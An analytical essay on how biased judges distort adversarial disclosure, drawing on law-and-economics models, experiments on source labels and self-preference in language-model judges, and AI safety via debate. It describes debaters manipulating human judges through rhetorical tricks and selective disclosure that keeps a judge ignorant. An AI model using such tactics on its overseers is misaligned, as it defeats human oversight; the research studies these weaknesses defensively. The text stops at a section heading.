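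The parties' spending would not correct this either. Suppose the strength of a case is proportional to the money spent on it, and each side's chance of winning equals the judge's final probability that it is right. If both sides value winning equally, they spend the same amount as each other whatever the judge's leaning. Each spends about half as much before the leaning judge as before a neutral one, because the outcome is less uncertain. Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contested Persuasion*, report that Roger Congleton found something similar: strong ideological conviction in a decision-maker tends to reduce lobbying when the two sides are otherwise alike.

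In the six-item example, the judge adds up points and B should win by 1, so a prior leaning towards A changes the verdict only if it is worth more than 1 point. With ten independent copies of every item, B's margin would be 10 and the leaning would have to exceed 10 points, but the presenter weight that reverses the verdict would still be 1.2. A prior leaning washes out when evidence can accumulate against it, and it persists when only the ratio between the two sides' cases matters.

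Accumulating evidence can reduce the effect of a prior leaning even if the parties can't buy more evidence. In the damages case with four estimates, a judge who started from 80,000 dollars and gave that figure the weight of one estimate would award 62,500 dollars after selective disclosure, compared with 55,000 if she had no starting value. With ten copies of each estimate, the same judge would award about 56,200. A judge who gave the claimant's estimates double weight would award 65,000 however many copies there were.

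### Which cases reach the jury

A prior leaning that washes out of the verdict can still affect who goes to court. Farmer and Pecorino found that when the parties can choose whether to take part, strong jury priors tend to lower the quality of the cases that plaintiffs file and defendants defend.

Suppose only 20 per cent of the valves in another shipment are faulty, so the buyer's claim is worth 200,000 dollars. Before a jury with no leaning, he would spend 160,000 dollars on tests and keep 40,000, which might not cover his lawyer's fees. A jury that started at 3 to 1 in his favour would still award 200,000 dollars, but he would need only one test and would keep 190,000, so he would probably sue. The verdict would be accurate, but the leaning would have caused a trial in which the supplier spent almost 150,000 dollars on tests.

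A stronger leaning also attracts the same weak claim and leads the jury to the wrong award. A jury starting at 20 against 2 would award 500,000 dollars even if the buyer tested nothing. That is an error of 300,000 dollars, nearly three times the same jury's error when 60 per cent of the valves were faulty, so the leaning attracts the cases in which it distorts the award most.

A jury's leaning towards suppliers can keep good claims out of court. If the jury started at 2 against 20 and 60 per cent of the valves were faulty, the buyer could expect an award of about 423,000 dollars and would spend about 211,000 on tests. He would keep roughly 212,000 dollars, compared with 360,000 before an unbiased jury, and might not sue. Someone who studied only the verdicts would miss the cases that such a jury had discouraged. Daughety and Reinganum conclude that, even without jury bias, the cost of competing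 over evidence can keep some deserving plaintiffs from filing.

Farmer and Pecorino found that the English rule, under which the loser pays the winner's legal costs, may worsen the effects of a strong jury bias. Botelho adds that, in their model, a party favoured by the jury but not by the facts spends more than its opponent under this rule. This is probably because a party that expects to win also expects its opponent to pay for its evidence, so the jury's leaning lowers the price of each item that party produces, as a presenter weight does.

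## When the judge also draws conclusions from silence

In the uniform example, favouring one side distorted the verdict only because the advocates chose what to show. A sceptical judge can sometimes prevent this by forcing full disclosure through unravelling, but only if she knows that an advocate holds evidence. If he might have none, she has to guess how likely he was to hold some, and that guess can be biased too.

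### Silence that may be innocent

Suppose a party is equally likely to be innocent or guilty. Half of innocent parties hold a document that clears them, guilty parties never do, and everyone who has the document shows it. Of 200 such parties, 50 innocent ones and all 100 guilty ones stay silent. If a party stays silent, the judge should therefore put the probability that it is innocent at 1/3.

Now suppose she distrusts this party. She assumes that an innocent party would hold the document 90 per cent of the time, perhaps because she thinks a company of its kind keeps records of everything. She then expects 10 silent innocent parties for every 100 silent guilty ones, and puts the probability of innocence at 0.09.

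| Judge | Belief in innocence after silence | Average belief, innocent parties | Average belief, guilty parties | Average belief, all parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-naive (ignores silence) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Sceptical, with the right assumption | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Sceptical and distrustful | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.32 |

Since half of all parties are innocent, the last column should be 0.50. The naive judge errs in the party's favour, and the distrustful judge errs by more against the party. The distrustful judge fully accepts the document whenever she sees it. Telling her to weigh evidence regardless of who presented it would not correct her, because she makes her mistake when nobody presents anything.

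Her distrust divides the odds of innocence by five, from 1 to 2 to 1 to 10. If a witness then gives evidence that is four times as likely if the party is innocent, a judge with the right assumption puts the probability of innocence at 0.67, and the distrustful judge puts it at only 0.29. This bias applies to every missing item, much as a presenter weight applies to every item shown, whereas a prior leaning enters the calculation only once. If there were three such documents, each of which an innocent party would independently hold half the time, and the party showed none, the right belief would be 0.11, but the distrustful judge's would be about 0.001.

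Most evidence varies in how much it helps or hurts an advocate. In Kartik and colleagues' model, an advocate who holds a piece of evidence discloses it if doing so would make the judge more favourable to him than staying silent would. So how she interprets silence also determines what evidence she sees. They find that the more likely an advocate is to hold evidence, the worse his silence looks and the more he discloses.

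Suppose an advocate who wants a high verdict holds an item half the time, and the item alone is equally likely to move the judge's belief to any value between 0 and 1. By their formula, silence leaves her belief at 0.41, and he shows any item that would move it higher. If she wrongly assumes that he holds an item 90 per cent of the time, and he knows it, both her belief after silence and his threshold for showing an item fall to 0.24.

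Her distrust brings out some evidence that he would otherwise have hidden. But when he is silent he usually has nothing to show, and the right belief would then be 0.43. If the truth counts as 1 or 0, listening to him rather than ignoring him reduces expected squared error by 0.026 for a judge with the right assumption, but by less than 0.006 for the distrustful judge. Her misinterpretation of silence outweighs the extra evidence, and she loses almost four fifths of the benefit of hearing him.

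### What an opponent adds

Kartik and colleagues find that when showing evidence is free, two opposed advocates with separate evidence each disclose exactly what they would have disclosed alone. Each wants his own message to leave the judge as favourable to him as possible, because that helps him whatever his opponent shows. Adding a second advocate gives the judge his evidence, but it does not remove a bias in how she interprets the first advocate's silence.

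When showing evidence reduces an advocate's payoff, adding a second advocate can leave the judge worse off. Kartik and colleagues give an example in which this happens even though the two advocates want opposite verdicts. Each advocate has evidence 80 per cent of the time. That evidence is conclusive 30 per cent of the time, and otherwise showing it would move the judge's belief from 0.5 to 0.3 or 0.7. Showing evidence reduces an advocate's payoff by as much as a 0.36 shift in her belief against him would.

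An upward advocate with no opponent would show a 0.7 item, because silence would leave the judge at 0.31 and showing it gains him 0.39. If he faces an opponent who shows only conclusive evidence, silence would leave the judge at about 0.34 on average. Showing the item now gains him slightly less than 0.36, so he withholds it. The opponent reasons the same way. The judge now has two possible sources of conclusive evidence but no longer sees anything weaker, and her expected squared error rises from 0.1864 to 0.19.

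The loss is small, but it shows that lowering the cost of evidence can backfire. If the cost rose to 0.38, there would be an equilibrium in which the judge did as well as with one advocate. Kartik and colleagues see such results as qualifying the claim that adversarial procedures bring out more information. When the main cost is for concealment, the judge always gains from a second advocate.

Opposed advocates who are certain to hold the same evidence reveal all of it. But if each may or may not hold the same item, and showing it carries no penalty, Kartik and colleagues prove that each discloses strictly less than he would alone. When neither shows anything, the judge cannot tell which of them might be hiding the item, so suspicion of one makes the other's silence count less against him.

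In the earlier example, suppose two opposed advocates each have an independent chance of one half of holding the item. If both stay silent, the judge's estimate is 0.5. The upward advocate therefore shows only items above 0.5, although alone he would have shown anything above 0.41. The judge is still better off with two advocates, because the opponent can show the items below 0.5. The reduction in her squared error rises from 0.026 with one advocate to 0.042 with two. But because each advocate discloses less when he has an opponent, some decision-makers would rather face only one.

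If she again assumes that the upward advocate holds the item 90 per cent of the time, her belief after silence is 0.31, when it should still be 0.5. Hearing the advocates then reduces her squared error by 0.023, a little over half the reduction it should produce. Shared access limits the harm from her distrust but does not remove it.

Che and Severinov (2017), in *Disclosure and Legal Advice*, describe this kind of effect as a shift in the burden of proof. In their model, the judge must rule for one of two parties, either of whom may hold the same piece of evidence. The party she considers more likely to be hiding it has to disclose more to avoid losing, and the opponent can disclose less. They prove that when nobody shows evidence, the best threshold for ruling is the one that follows from the correct probabilities. A judge who overestimates how often one party holds evidence will use a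 different threshold and make worse rulings on average.

### When a lawyer's advice matters

A party might hope a good lawyer could protect him from such a judge. In Che and Severinov's model, the ruling also depends on how strong the case is in law. Only lawyers and the judge can assess this, so a lawyer can tell a client whether a particular letter would help or hurt.

This advice makes no difference if it is free and lawyers disclose everything favourable. A defendant without a lawyer may show a letter that hurts him, but only where the law is so unfavourable that he would also have lost by staying silent. If he withholds a letter that would have helped, he would have won without it. The result holds even if the judge is wrong about how likely each party is to hold evidence, so free advice of this kind would not protect a party she distrusts.

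Advice does matter if a lawyer can credibly withhold favourable evidence that the client does not need. Some criminal defence lawyers are known for calling very few witnesses. When such a lawyer presents nothing, the judge has less reason to suspect the lawyer of hiding something bad, and becomes relatively more suspicious of the other side. This helps the client but makes rulings less accurate. Both sides have a reason to hire such lawyers, although they cannot both gain from doing so.

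In one equilibrium, a party with no evidence pays for a lawyer to signal that he is not hiding anything. Parties with very bad evidence also hire lawyers to imitate him, while parties with moderately bad evidence save the fee and disclose. A higher fee therefore leads to more disclosure and better rulings.

This works only if the judge thinks badly of a party who has neither a lawyer nor evidence to show. A party with nothing to show who could not afford the fee would be in much the same position as the innocent party without the clearing document. In another equilibrium, nobody pays for a lawyer and the judge learns nothing from whether a party has one.

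Cross-examination is a more direct way to find out whether silence is innocent, since it lets one side try to persuade the court that the other has withheld something relevant. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi compare trials with and without it and find that it makes adjudication worse unless there are appropriate safeguards.

### When showing evidence looks suspicious

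A judge may also draw conclusions from an advocate's decision to show an item. Bull and Watson (2018), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, imagine a defendant accused of robbing a shop at 10 p.m. He has a security video of himself at a stadium 20 miles away at 9.20 p.m. An innocent person is more likely to appear on such a video, but a careful criminal might have deliberately walked past the camera before driving to the shop.

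Bull and Watson separate two things a jury can learn from the video. The first, which they call the face-value signal, is what the video's existence suggests about guilt. The second is what the defendant's choice to show it suggests about him, which depends on which defendants the jury expects to show such a video.

Suppose that half of defendants are innocent, and that 20 per cent of innocent defendants and 10 per cent of guilty ones appear on the video. If every defendant on the video shows it, the jury should put the probability of innocence at 2/3 when it sees the video. But innocent defendants might withhold it for fear that the jury will suspect a staged alibi, while guilty ones might show it because they expect the jury to believe them. If the jury thinks that only innocent defendants would show the video, it will treat the video as proof of innocence even though only guilty defendants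 are showing it.

Each of them acts reasonably given their beliefs about the others. If everyone showed the video and the jury knew this, the evidence would reduce the jury's expected squared error from 0.250 to 0.245. In the confused case, the error rises to 0.293. The potential harm is much larger than the benefit, and Bull and Watson prove that it is always larger when this kind of confusion is possible.

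Strong evidence does not have this problem. If a video points towards innocence no matter what kind of defendant shows it, every defendant who has it will show it, and the jury can take it at face value. Bull and Watson mention Juan Catalan, who faced murder charges until a video placed him at a Los Angeles Dodgers game at exactly the time of the crime. Weak evidence is more dangerous because the jury's view of the defendant can outweigh it. The same weak video might help a defendant jurors trust and hurt one they already suspect of scheming.

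Bull and Watson therefore argue that courts should sometimes exclude relevant but weak evidence, as Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence allows when there is a danger of misleading the jury. They also suggest admitting some weak documents only as a bundle, and compelling disclosure where the court can check for itself that a document exists.

The case for exclusion depends on people misjudging one another. The video could not mislead jurors who knew which defendants would show it. Bull and Watson reply that jurors and litigants often have little experience of court, and that experienced lawyers can only partly align the two groups' expectations. But Bull and Watson apply a demanding standard, judging a rule by the worst outcome that reasonable people could produce. A court that thought such misjudgments unlikely would have less reason to exclude the video.

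### Giving the gaps some weight

A judge who cannot work out what silence means might use a simpler correction. Cao and Sun consider a judge who knows how many items each side could have shown and substitutes her starting value, a₀, for each missing item. She gives each substitute a fraction λ of the weight the missing item would have had.

When an advocate shows an item, he now replaces some of the weight on a₀. If the verdict is y, the upward advocate gains by showing an item above

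t = λa₀ + (1 − λ)y

and his opponent gains by showing an item below it. If λ is 0, t is the verdict itself, as before. If λ is 1, t is always a₀, however the judge weights the two sides.

The table applies this to the uniform example, with large stocks, a starting value of 0.5 and nine times as much weight on the upward advocate's items.

| Weight on a gap (λ) | Cutoff for showing items | Upward advocate shows | Verdict |
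|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 25% of his stock | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 43% | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.60 |

As long as shown items count for more than gaps, the bias still changes what the advocates disclose, and the favoured side still shows less. When the two count equally, the bias no longer affects disclosure, but the judge still gives too much weight to the upward advocate's high items. Filling the gaps reduces the error from 0.25 to 0.10 at most.

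The correction can also bring back the effect of a prior leaning that would otherwise have disappeared. Suppose the judge gives both sides equal weight but starts from 0.3. In large stocks, she would reach 0.5 if she ignored the gaps. If she gave them full weight, she would reach only 0.40, however many items there were, because the number of gaps grows with the number of items. Cao and Sun note that if the starting value is too far from the truth, it may be impossible to correct the verdict by changing how weight is divided between the two sides.

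They present this rule as a test of their earlier results and do not claim that it describes correct reasoning about silence. The rule assigns the same value to every missing item, whichever advocate left it out. A sceptical judge would expect the upward advocate's missing items to be low and the other advocate's to be high.

### How far people correct for selection

In experiments, people are usually less sceptical than they should be in theory. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had participants play a simple game in which a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not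 sceptical enough about withheld information.

The exception matters for trials because most jurors decide few cases and may never learn whether they were right. In the clearing-document example, an overly trusting judge might assume that innocent parties hold the document only a quarter of the time. After silence, she would then put the probability of innocence at 0.43 instead of 0.33. If she made this mistake about one side and the distrustful judge's mistake about the other, she would treat the first side's silence too leniently and the second's too harshly. An experiment with one sender cannot show whether people do this, because it has no second side to compare.

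The experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* tested whether disclosing one attribute makes people more suspicious about another. Senders disclosed more unfavourable information when they could disclose two attributes instead of one. They expected receivers to become more sceptical about a missing attribute, particularly if they disclosed only the other, but receivers did not. The additional disclosure came from this mistaken expectation, so it might disappear once senders learned how receivers behaved.

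An advocate can also mislead without leaving a visible gap, by choosing his best items when he has room for only a few. Suppose he can show one item and his evidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1. On average, the best of four items would be 0.8 and the best of nine would be 0.9, although the truth is 0.5. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of selection in an experiment and compared its effects with those of concealment. They varied how much evidence was available and how many items the sender could disclose, and the results matched the main qualitative predictions of their model.

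Cao and Sun cite this experiment and the one by Jin and colleagues in support of their selection-naive judge. Even a careful judge would find it hard to correct fully for selection in the single-item case. She would need to know whether the advocate had chosen from four items or nine, but he would have used all his allowed space either way.

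## What experiments show about biased judges in debates

Researchers can stage a debate on a question with a known answer, vary one feature and see how the verdicts change. Several recent experiments do this with AI debaters. Other experiments test, without a debate, whether a judge rates the same text differently when the name attached to it changes.

### Rhetoric in detective stories

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both had the complete story and were told not to invent facts, so they drew on the same evidence. Each gave an opening statement, an argument and a rebuttal. The judges were people recruited online who read the debate but not the story.

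The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in four ways, each meant to exploit a weakness in human judgment. Anchoring meant building the later reasoning around facts already stated in the opening. Verbosity meant using more words and adding a supporting reason. The other two changes were a recurring logical fallacy, such as a false dilemma, and jargon that sounded expert but added no substance. The researchers applied each change to the true side in some debates and to the false side in others, which produced 64 altered debates, or 68 with the four originals.

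Each of 369 participants judged one debate. On average, an intervention moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. In a debate that would otherwise have split the judges evenly, about 59 per cent would favour that side. The estimates for single interventions ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant alone. Only about 75 people saw each intervention, too few to show which ones work.

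The 8.6 points probably overstate what a typical attempt at these styles would achieve, because the researchers screened the altered debates for their effect on verdicts before showing them to participants. Six language models judged every debate, and the researchers kept an altered debate only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the altered side and none changed in the other direction. They regenerated any debate that failed this test.

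The researchers also left the other side's speeches as they were in the original debate, so the opponent had no chance to point out the fallacy or the padding. Supporters of debate expect much of its benefit to come from such replies. On the other hand, the interventions were not tailored to individual judges, and the models had not been trained to win, so a debater with those advantages might do better.

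The 88 participants who correctly identified which side was using the intervention chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. Noticing a trick may protect a judge, but the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and some participants may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. The same doubt applies to the finding that participants who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who gave other reasons.

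The participants knew the debaters only as Side A and Side B, so the study tests the effect of style rather than the presenter's identity. A persuasive style may act much like a presenter weight, since it strengthens whatever a speaker presents. But an opponent can adopt the same style, whereas he can't do much about a judge who trusts him less because of who he is.

### Who speaks first

Speaking order seemed to matter even more in this study. Participants were right 63 per cent of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41 per cent when that accuser spoke second.

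However, Liu and colleagues kept the speaking order fixed within each story, so the culprit's accuser spoke first in every version of two stories and second in every version of the other two. The 22-point gap is therefore also a gap between two pairs of stories, and the first pair may have been easier. The verdicts of the six model judges are a little evidence against this. In the unaltered debates, they named the culprit in 5 of 12 verdicts on the first pair and 8 of 12 on the second. But the stories that are easier for models may not be easier for people, and with four stories it's hard to rule out other differences between the pairs.

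A better test would run the same debate in both orders. *Debate-to-Detect* (2025) does this with model judges, swapping the speaking order and the names of the sides in debates about 100 real and 100 fake news items.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people already disagreed. They recruited 68 judges, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom doubted it. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against published research, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones.

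In each debate, one copy of GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, argued that the claim was true, and another argued that it was false. They cited sources over three rounds, and the judge could question them. For comparison, the same judges heard a single GPT-4o adviser argue for a randomly chosen side. The judges answered before and after each session, and there were 448 sessions of each kind.

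| Judges | Format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the consensus | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Accepted the consensus | Single adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Doubted the consensus | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Doubted the consensus | Single adviser | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points, both for judges who accepted the consensus and for those who doubted it. The paper's abstract gives 15.2 and 4.7 points respectively, but those figures compare final accuracy after a debate with final accuracy after hearing an adviser. About half of the 15.2-point difference comes from the adviser lowering accuracy, and the 4.7-point difference is not statistically significant.

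The adviser did the most harm when it argued for a falsehood to a judge who had started out right. Only 39.5 per cent of judges who accepted the consensus still gave the right answer afterwards, compared with 60.9 per cent of the doubters. This supports the case for hearing a second advocate, because a judge who would have trusted a misleading adviser then hears what is wrong with its argument.

The evidence that debate removes a prior leaning is weaker. The two groups began with almost the same accuracy on the specific claims, so their general attitudes had not made one much less accurate than the other. Similar accuracy afterwards also does not show that the groups agreed, because one might have accepted too many alarming claims and the other too many reassuring ones.

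Debates corrected judges' wrong initial answers less often when the judges were more confident in them. The correction rate was 61.5 per cent for judges with little confidence, 50.0 per cent for those with moderate confidence and 33.3 per cent for those with strong confidence. An averaging judge would behave in much this way, because the more weight she puts on her starting value, the more evidence it takes to move her. But confident mistakes may also have been more common on harder claims, which would produce the same pattern.

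In Froeb and Kobayashi's model, a judge's bias cancels out because the disfavoured party gathers more evidence. This experiment could not reproduce that effect because both debaters had three rounds whatever the judge believed. A test would have to let debaters pay for extra evidence and see whether the disfavoured one bought more.

The researchers also gave language models personas based on the human judges, including their beliefs about COVID-19. These models were right 78.5 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1 per cent for people and 69.8 per cent for a model without a persona. Since the models were more accurate than the people they imitated, a model told to hold a belief may be a poor substitute for a person who holds it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) finds that a model judge's prior beliefs matter in debates on subjective questions, but its design can't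 measure whether the judge's verdicts are accurate.

### The same text under another name

The most direct way to look for a presenter or origin weight is to keep the text fixed and change its attributed source. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues did this with 505 people in *Label Over Logic?* (2026). Each participant rated the logic of 32 news comments, half of which contained a fallacy, on a five-point scale. Some read that a person had written the comments, others read that an AI had, and others saw no label.

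Fallacious comments scored 2.40 on average without a label and 3.35 when the label named a human author. Sound comments averaged 3.84, and their ratings hardly depended on the label. Calling the author human therefore removed about two thirds of the gap between sound and fallacious comments. This large effect is slightly puzzling, because people would presumably assume that a person wrote an unlabelled comment. Participants also finished about three minutes sooner when the label named a human author, with or without AI assistance, so they may have read less critically.

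Three language models rated the same comments under different labels, and their ratings did not differ significantly between any two labels. Other studies do find that models respond to labels. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) cites an experiment in which both people and models trusted the same content more when it was labelled as written by a human. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), GPT-4o's verdicts shifted by 18 per cent towards answers attributed to an expert over answers from an unknown source, and a human label produced a shift of 7 per cent. The models seldom mentioned the label when they explained their verdicts, so anyone checking their explanations for bias would miss most of it.

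The effect of a source label can depend heavily on what the text says. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked four models how far they agreed with 4,800 statements, each under ten attributions. All four agreed less when told the author was a person from China. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, showed the largest drop, about 6 per cent on average. It rated its agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwanese independence at 85 per cent when the author was "a person" and zero when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. But on the war in Gaza, it agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese authors.

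Newer models still respond to labels, though usually less strongly. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon give four of his own documents a score out of ten for writing quality. Only the filename changed, for example from "Document" to "Document from Claude". He collected 152 scores for every combination of model, document and filename, enough to detect small differences. Naming an AI as the source changed the average score by 0.1 to 0.2 points, with the OpenAI and Google models giving lower scores and the Anthropic model giving higher ones.

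The effects on individual documents were larger, but they partly cancel out in these averages. Claude scored one document 0.75 points higher when it carried Claude's name rather than a rival's, and scored another 0.56 points lower. These shifts are substantial, since Claude's average scores for its most and least favoured documents were only 1.9 points apart. Popov found no consistent preference for a model's own name on these documents, but found some self-preference in a second study of texts written by models.

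These results fit badly with treating presenter weight as one fixed factor. Cao and Sun's balance equation could still describe a judge whose bias varies between items, because it allows a different weight for each one. But if a name helps some items and hurts others, a single share for each side might not capture the judge's bias, and an advocate would have to guess how the judge would receive each item. A score for writing quality also differs from the weight a judge gives to evidence.

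### A label on somebody's selection

In most of these experiments, the person named on the label supposedly both wrote and presented the text, so the results can't separate presenter weight from origin weight. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, came closer to separating them. Ten language models each made 30 selections of 20 sentences from the same list of 200 story ingredients, such as events and characters. The models then judged these selections on a seven-point scale. Because the list was shared, the selections could differ only in which sentences were chosen.

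Without labels, the models on average showed no preference for their own selections, after the researchers adjusted for differences in quality and strictness and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. But when the prompt called a selection the judge's own, the judge scored it on average 0.43 points higher than when the prompt attributed it to another language model, regardless of who had actually chosen the sentences. Six of the ten judges both raised scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered scores for selections labelled as another model's.

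When the researchers repeated the experiment with research proposals, the label had a smaller effect on the overall score, raising it by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. It lowered scores for feasibility.

Of the experiments, this one comes closest to testing presenter weight. The label names who made the selection, while the items come from the same pool. But the selections did not bear on any disputed fact, and no opponent chose items to support the other side. The experiment can therefore show that a label changes a judge's opinion of a selection, but not whether it leads her to a false verdict.

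Names can also affect the debaters. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) finds that when several models discuss a question, knowing who gave each answer mostly makes them conform to the others, though some stick to their own answers instead.

### Labels for reliable and unreliable sources

A test of origin weight should change what the judge believes about a source without changing who presents the evidence. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, gave fact-checking models a claim and several pieces of evidence, each with a label rating its source's reliability. They then swapped the high and low ratings without changing any text or source name. The swap changed 4 to 23 per cent of confident verdicts from Qwen3 models and 16 to 50 per cent of those from Veri-R1, a model trained specifically to check claims.

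Su and colleagues hold that such labels should affect a model's confidence and its decision to look for more evidence, but not its verdict. This standard is demanding because a judge who learns that her main source is unreliable has good reason to withdraw a verdict based on it. Most of the changes were between a definite verdict and "not enough information".

In the main test, 13 to 40 per cent of the changes in verdict were reversals between "supported" and "refuted", which are harder to defend. For one model, about three quarters of the reversals happened when the swap downgraded all the highly rated sources and upgraded none. Lower trust in those sources might justify less confidence in the original verdict, but it gives no reason to believe the opposite.

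Training can make the problem worse. When the researchers trained the larger Qwen3 model to reach correct verdicts, the share of confident verdicts that changed in the main test rose from 10.5 to 15.0 per cent, although the training never rewarded attention to the labels. In the training data, every claim with evidence from a low-rated source was false, so the model may have learned to treat a low rating as a sign that a claim is false.

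### What each finding can test

Experiments have studied all four departures from an ideal judge, but most examine only the judge's behaviour. In these, the researchers choose what evidence she sees, and the advocates do not adapt to her bias.

| Departure | Closest experiment | What it can test | What it cannot test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior leaning | Rahman and colleagues | Whether debate helps judges who start with an opinion | Whether the disfavoured side cancels the leaning by producing more evidence |
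| Presenter weight | Chae and colleagues | Whether the same selection scores higher under another chooser's name | Whether opposed advocates make the bias more harmful by choosing what to show |
| Origin weight | Su and colleagues | Whether a source's rating changes the verdict on fixed evidence | Whether an opponent can limit the bias by showing damaging items from the trusted source |
| Selection naivety | Jin and colleagues | Whether people are suspicious enough of missing information | Whether they excuse one side's silence more readily than the other's |

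The detective debates don't fully fit any row. They have opposed advocates and a correct answer, but the researchers planned in advance which facts each side would use, and the judges had no reason to trust one speaker more than the other.

No published experiment seems to give judges a reason to favour one debater and also let the debaters choose which evidence to reveal. Experiments have therefore not tested Cao and Sun's prediction that a bias does more harm when advocates choose what to show.

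Researchers could test this with four groups of judges. Two groups would see all the evidence, and two would see only what the debaters chose to reveal. Within each pair, one group would see neutral names and the other would see a label that made one debater seem more trustworthy. Each debater would hold separate evidence and know which label the judge had seen. If the theory is right, the label should affect verdicts more when the debaters choose the evidence, and the trusted debater should reveal a smaller share of its evidence. The researchers could check this because they would know what each debater withheld.

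## What the results mean for AI debate

Researchers have to rely mainly on theory to predict how a judge who favours one debater would affect AI debate, and most of that theory assumes a judge who treats both debaters alike.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two AI systems to argue before a human judge. Both systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The training rewards each system only for winning, so the game is zero-sum. The debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, but once they have committed to different answers, they are advocates rewarded for opposite verdicts.

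The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The judge must be able to settle the last, smallest point in dispute, even if she cannot answer the whole question herself. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and Bob says she is wrong. Alice splits the range in half and gives a count for each half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, so Bob picks a half with a wrong count and she splits it again. After about 20 rounds they are arguing over whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

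With perfect debaters, debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues treat this only as an analogy, because the proof replaces the human judge with a reliable algorithm. They worry that real judges may accept a false statement because they already believe it.

When a question concerns a large body of material, the debaters reveal parts of it, and the proposal requires that they cannot falsify what they reveal. The paper's one experiment is a small disclosure game. Two programs saw a handwritten digit that was hidden from the judge, an image classifier. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and each revealed three pixels to the judge. The researchers had trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels, so it was selection-naive.

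The judge named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time from six random pixels. The honest program won 88.9 per cent of the debates in which the judge only had to choose between two digits. It won 74.4 per cent of the debates in a harder version, where the judge considered all ten digits and any mistake counted as a win for the lying program. The harder version is the fairer comparison with the random-pixel result.

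In the two-digit version, most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the programs could reveal only pixels with ink on them. An honest program could have disproved an 8 by revealing a blank pixel where an 8 would have ink, but the rules didn't allow that.

### When debaters can show only facts

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) describes the world as a long list of features. The answer to a question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Both debaters know every feature. Each states an answer, then they take turns revealing N features each. The judge forms an estimate and rewards the debater whose answer is closer to it. She updates correctly on each feature but is selection-naive. Kovařík and Carey leave out lies, arguing that an opponent would point them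 out and the judge could check and punish them.

If the answer depends on N features or fewer, where N is the number of turns each debater has, the debate reaches the true answer, because either debater can reveal everything relevant without the other's help. With one more feature, it can fail. Suppose each debater has ten turns, and the question is whether an odd number of eleven switches are on. If each switch is equally likely to be on or off, the judge learns nothing about the answer from ten settings, since the eleventh could still make the number odd or even. A debater can therefore keep her ignorant by spending his turns on irrelevant features. The only optimal answer for either debater is then 0.5, although the true answer is always 0 or 1.

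The error can be even larger. Suppose the question is whether all eleven switches are on, and the judge thinks each switch is almost certainly off until she sees it. If all eleven are on and an honest debater reveals ten of them, the judge's estimate will still be near 0 when it should be 1.

Both debaters had access to all the evidence in these examples, but neither had enough turns to show it all. Limited turns can also distort a debate in which the judge adds up independent items, because a few strong items can outweigh many weak ones that would total more. For example, suppose ten items are worth +1 each and two are worth −3 each. The full total is +4. If each side may show two items, the judge sees +2 and −6 and decides the wrong way. The side with the weaker but more numerous items needs seven turns to win.

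Kovařík and Carey suggest representing a biased judge as one who starts with the wrong probabilities for the possible worlds. These can make her lean towards one answer before the debate or misjudge what a particular feature implies. But her estimate depends only on which features she has seen, not on who revealed them, so this model cannot represent a presenter weight. If the debaters reveal every relevant feature, the answer follows from the features and her mistaken starting probabilities no longer matter, provided she had not ruled out the true world altogether. A presenter weight could still mislead her if she discounted facts from one of the debaters.

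### When debaters can say anything

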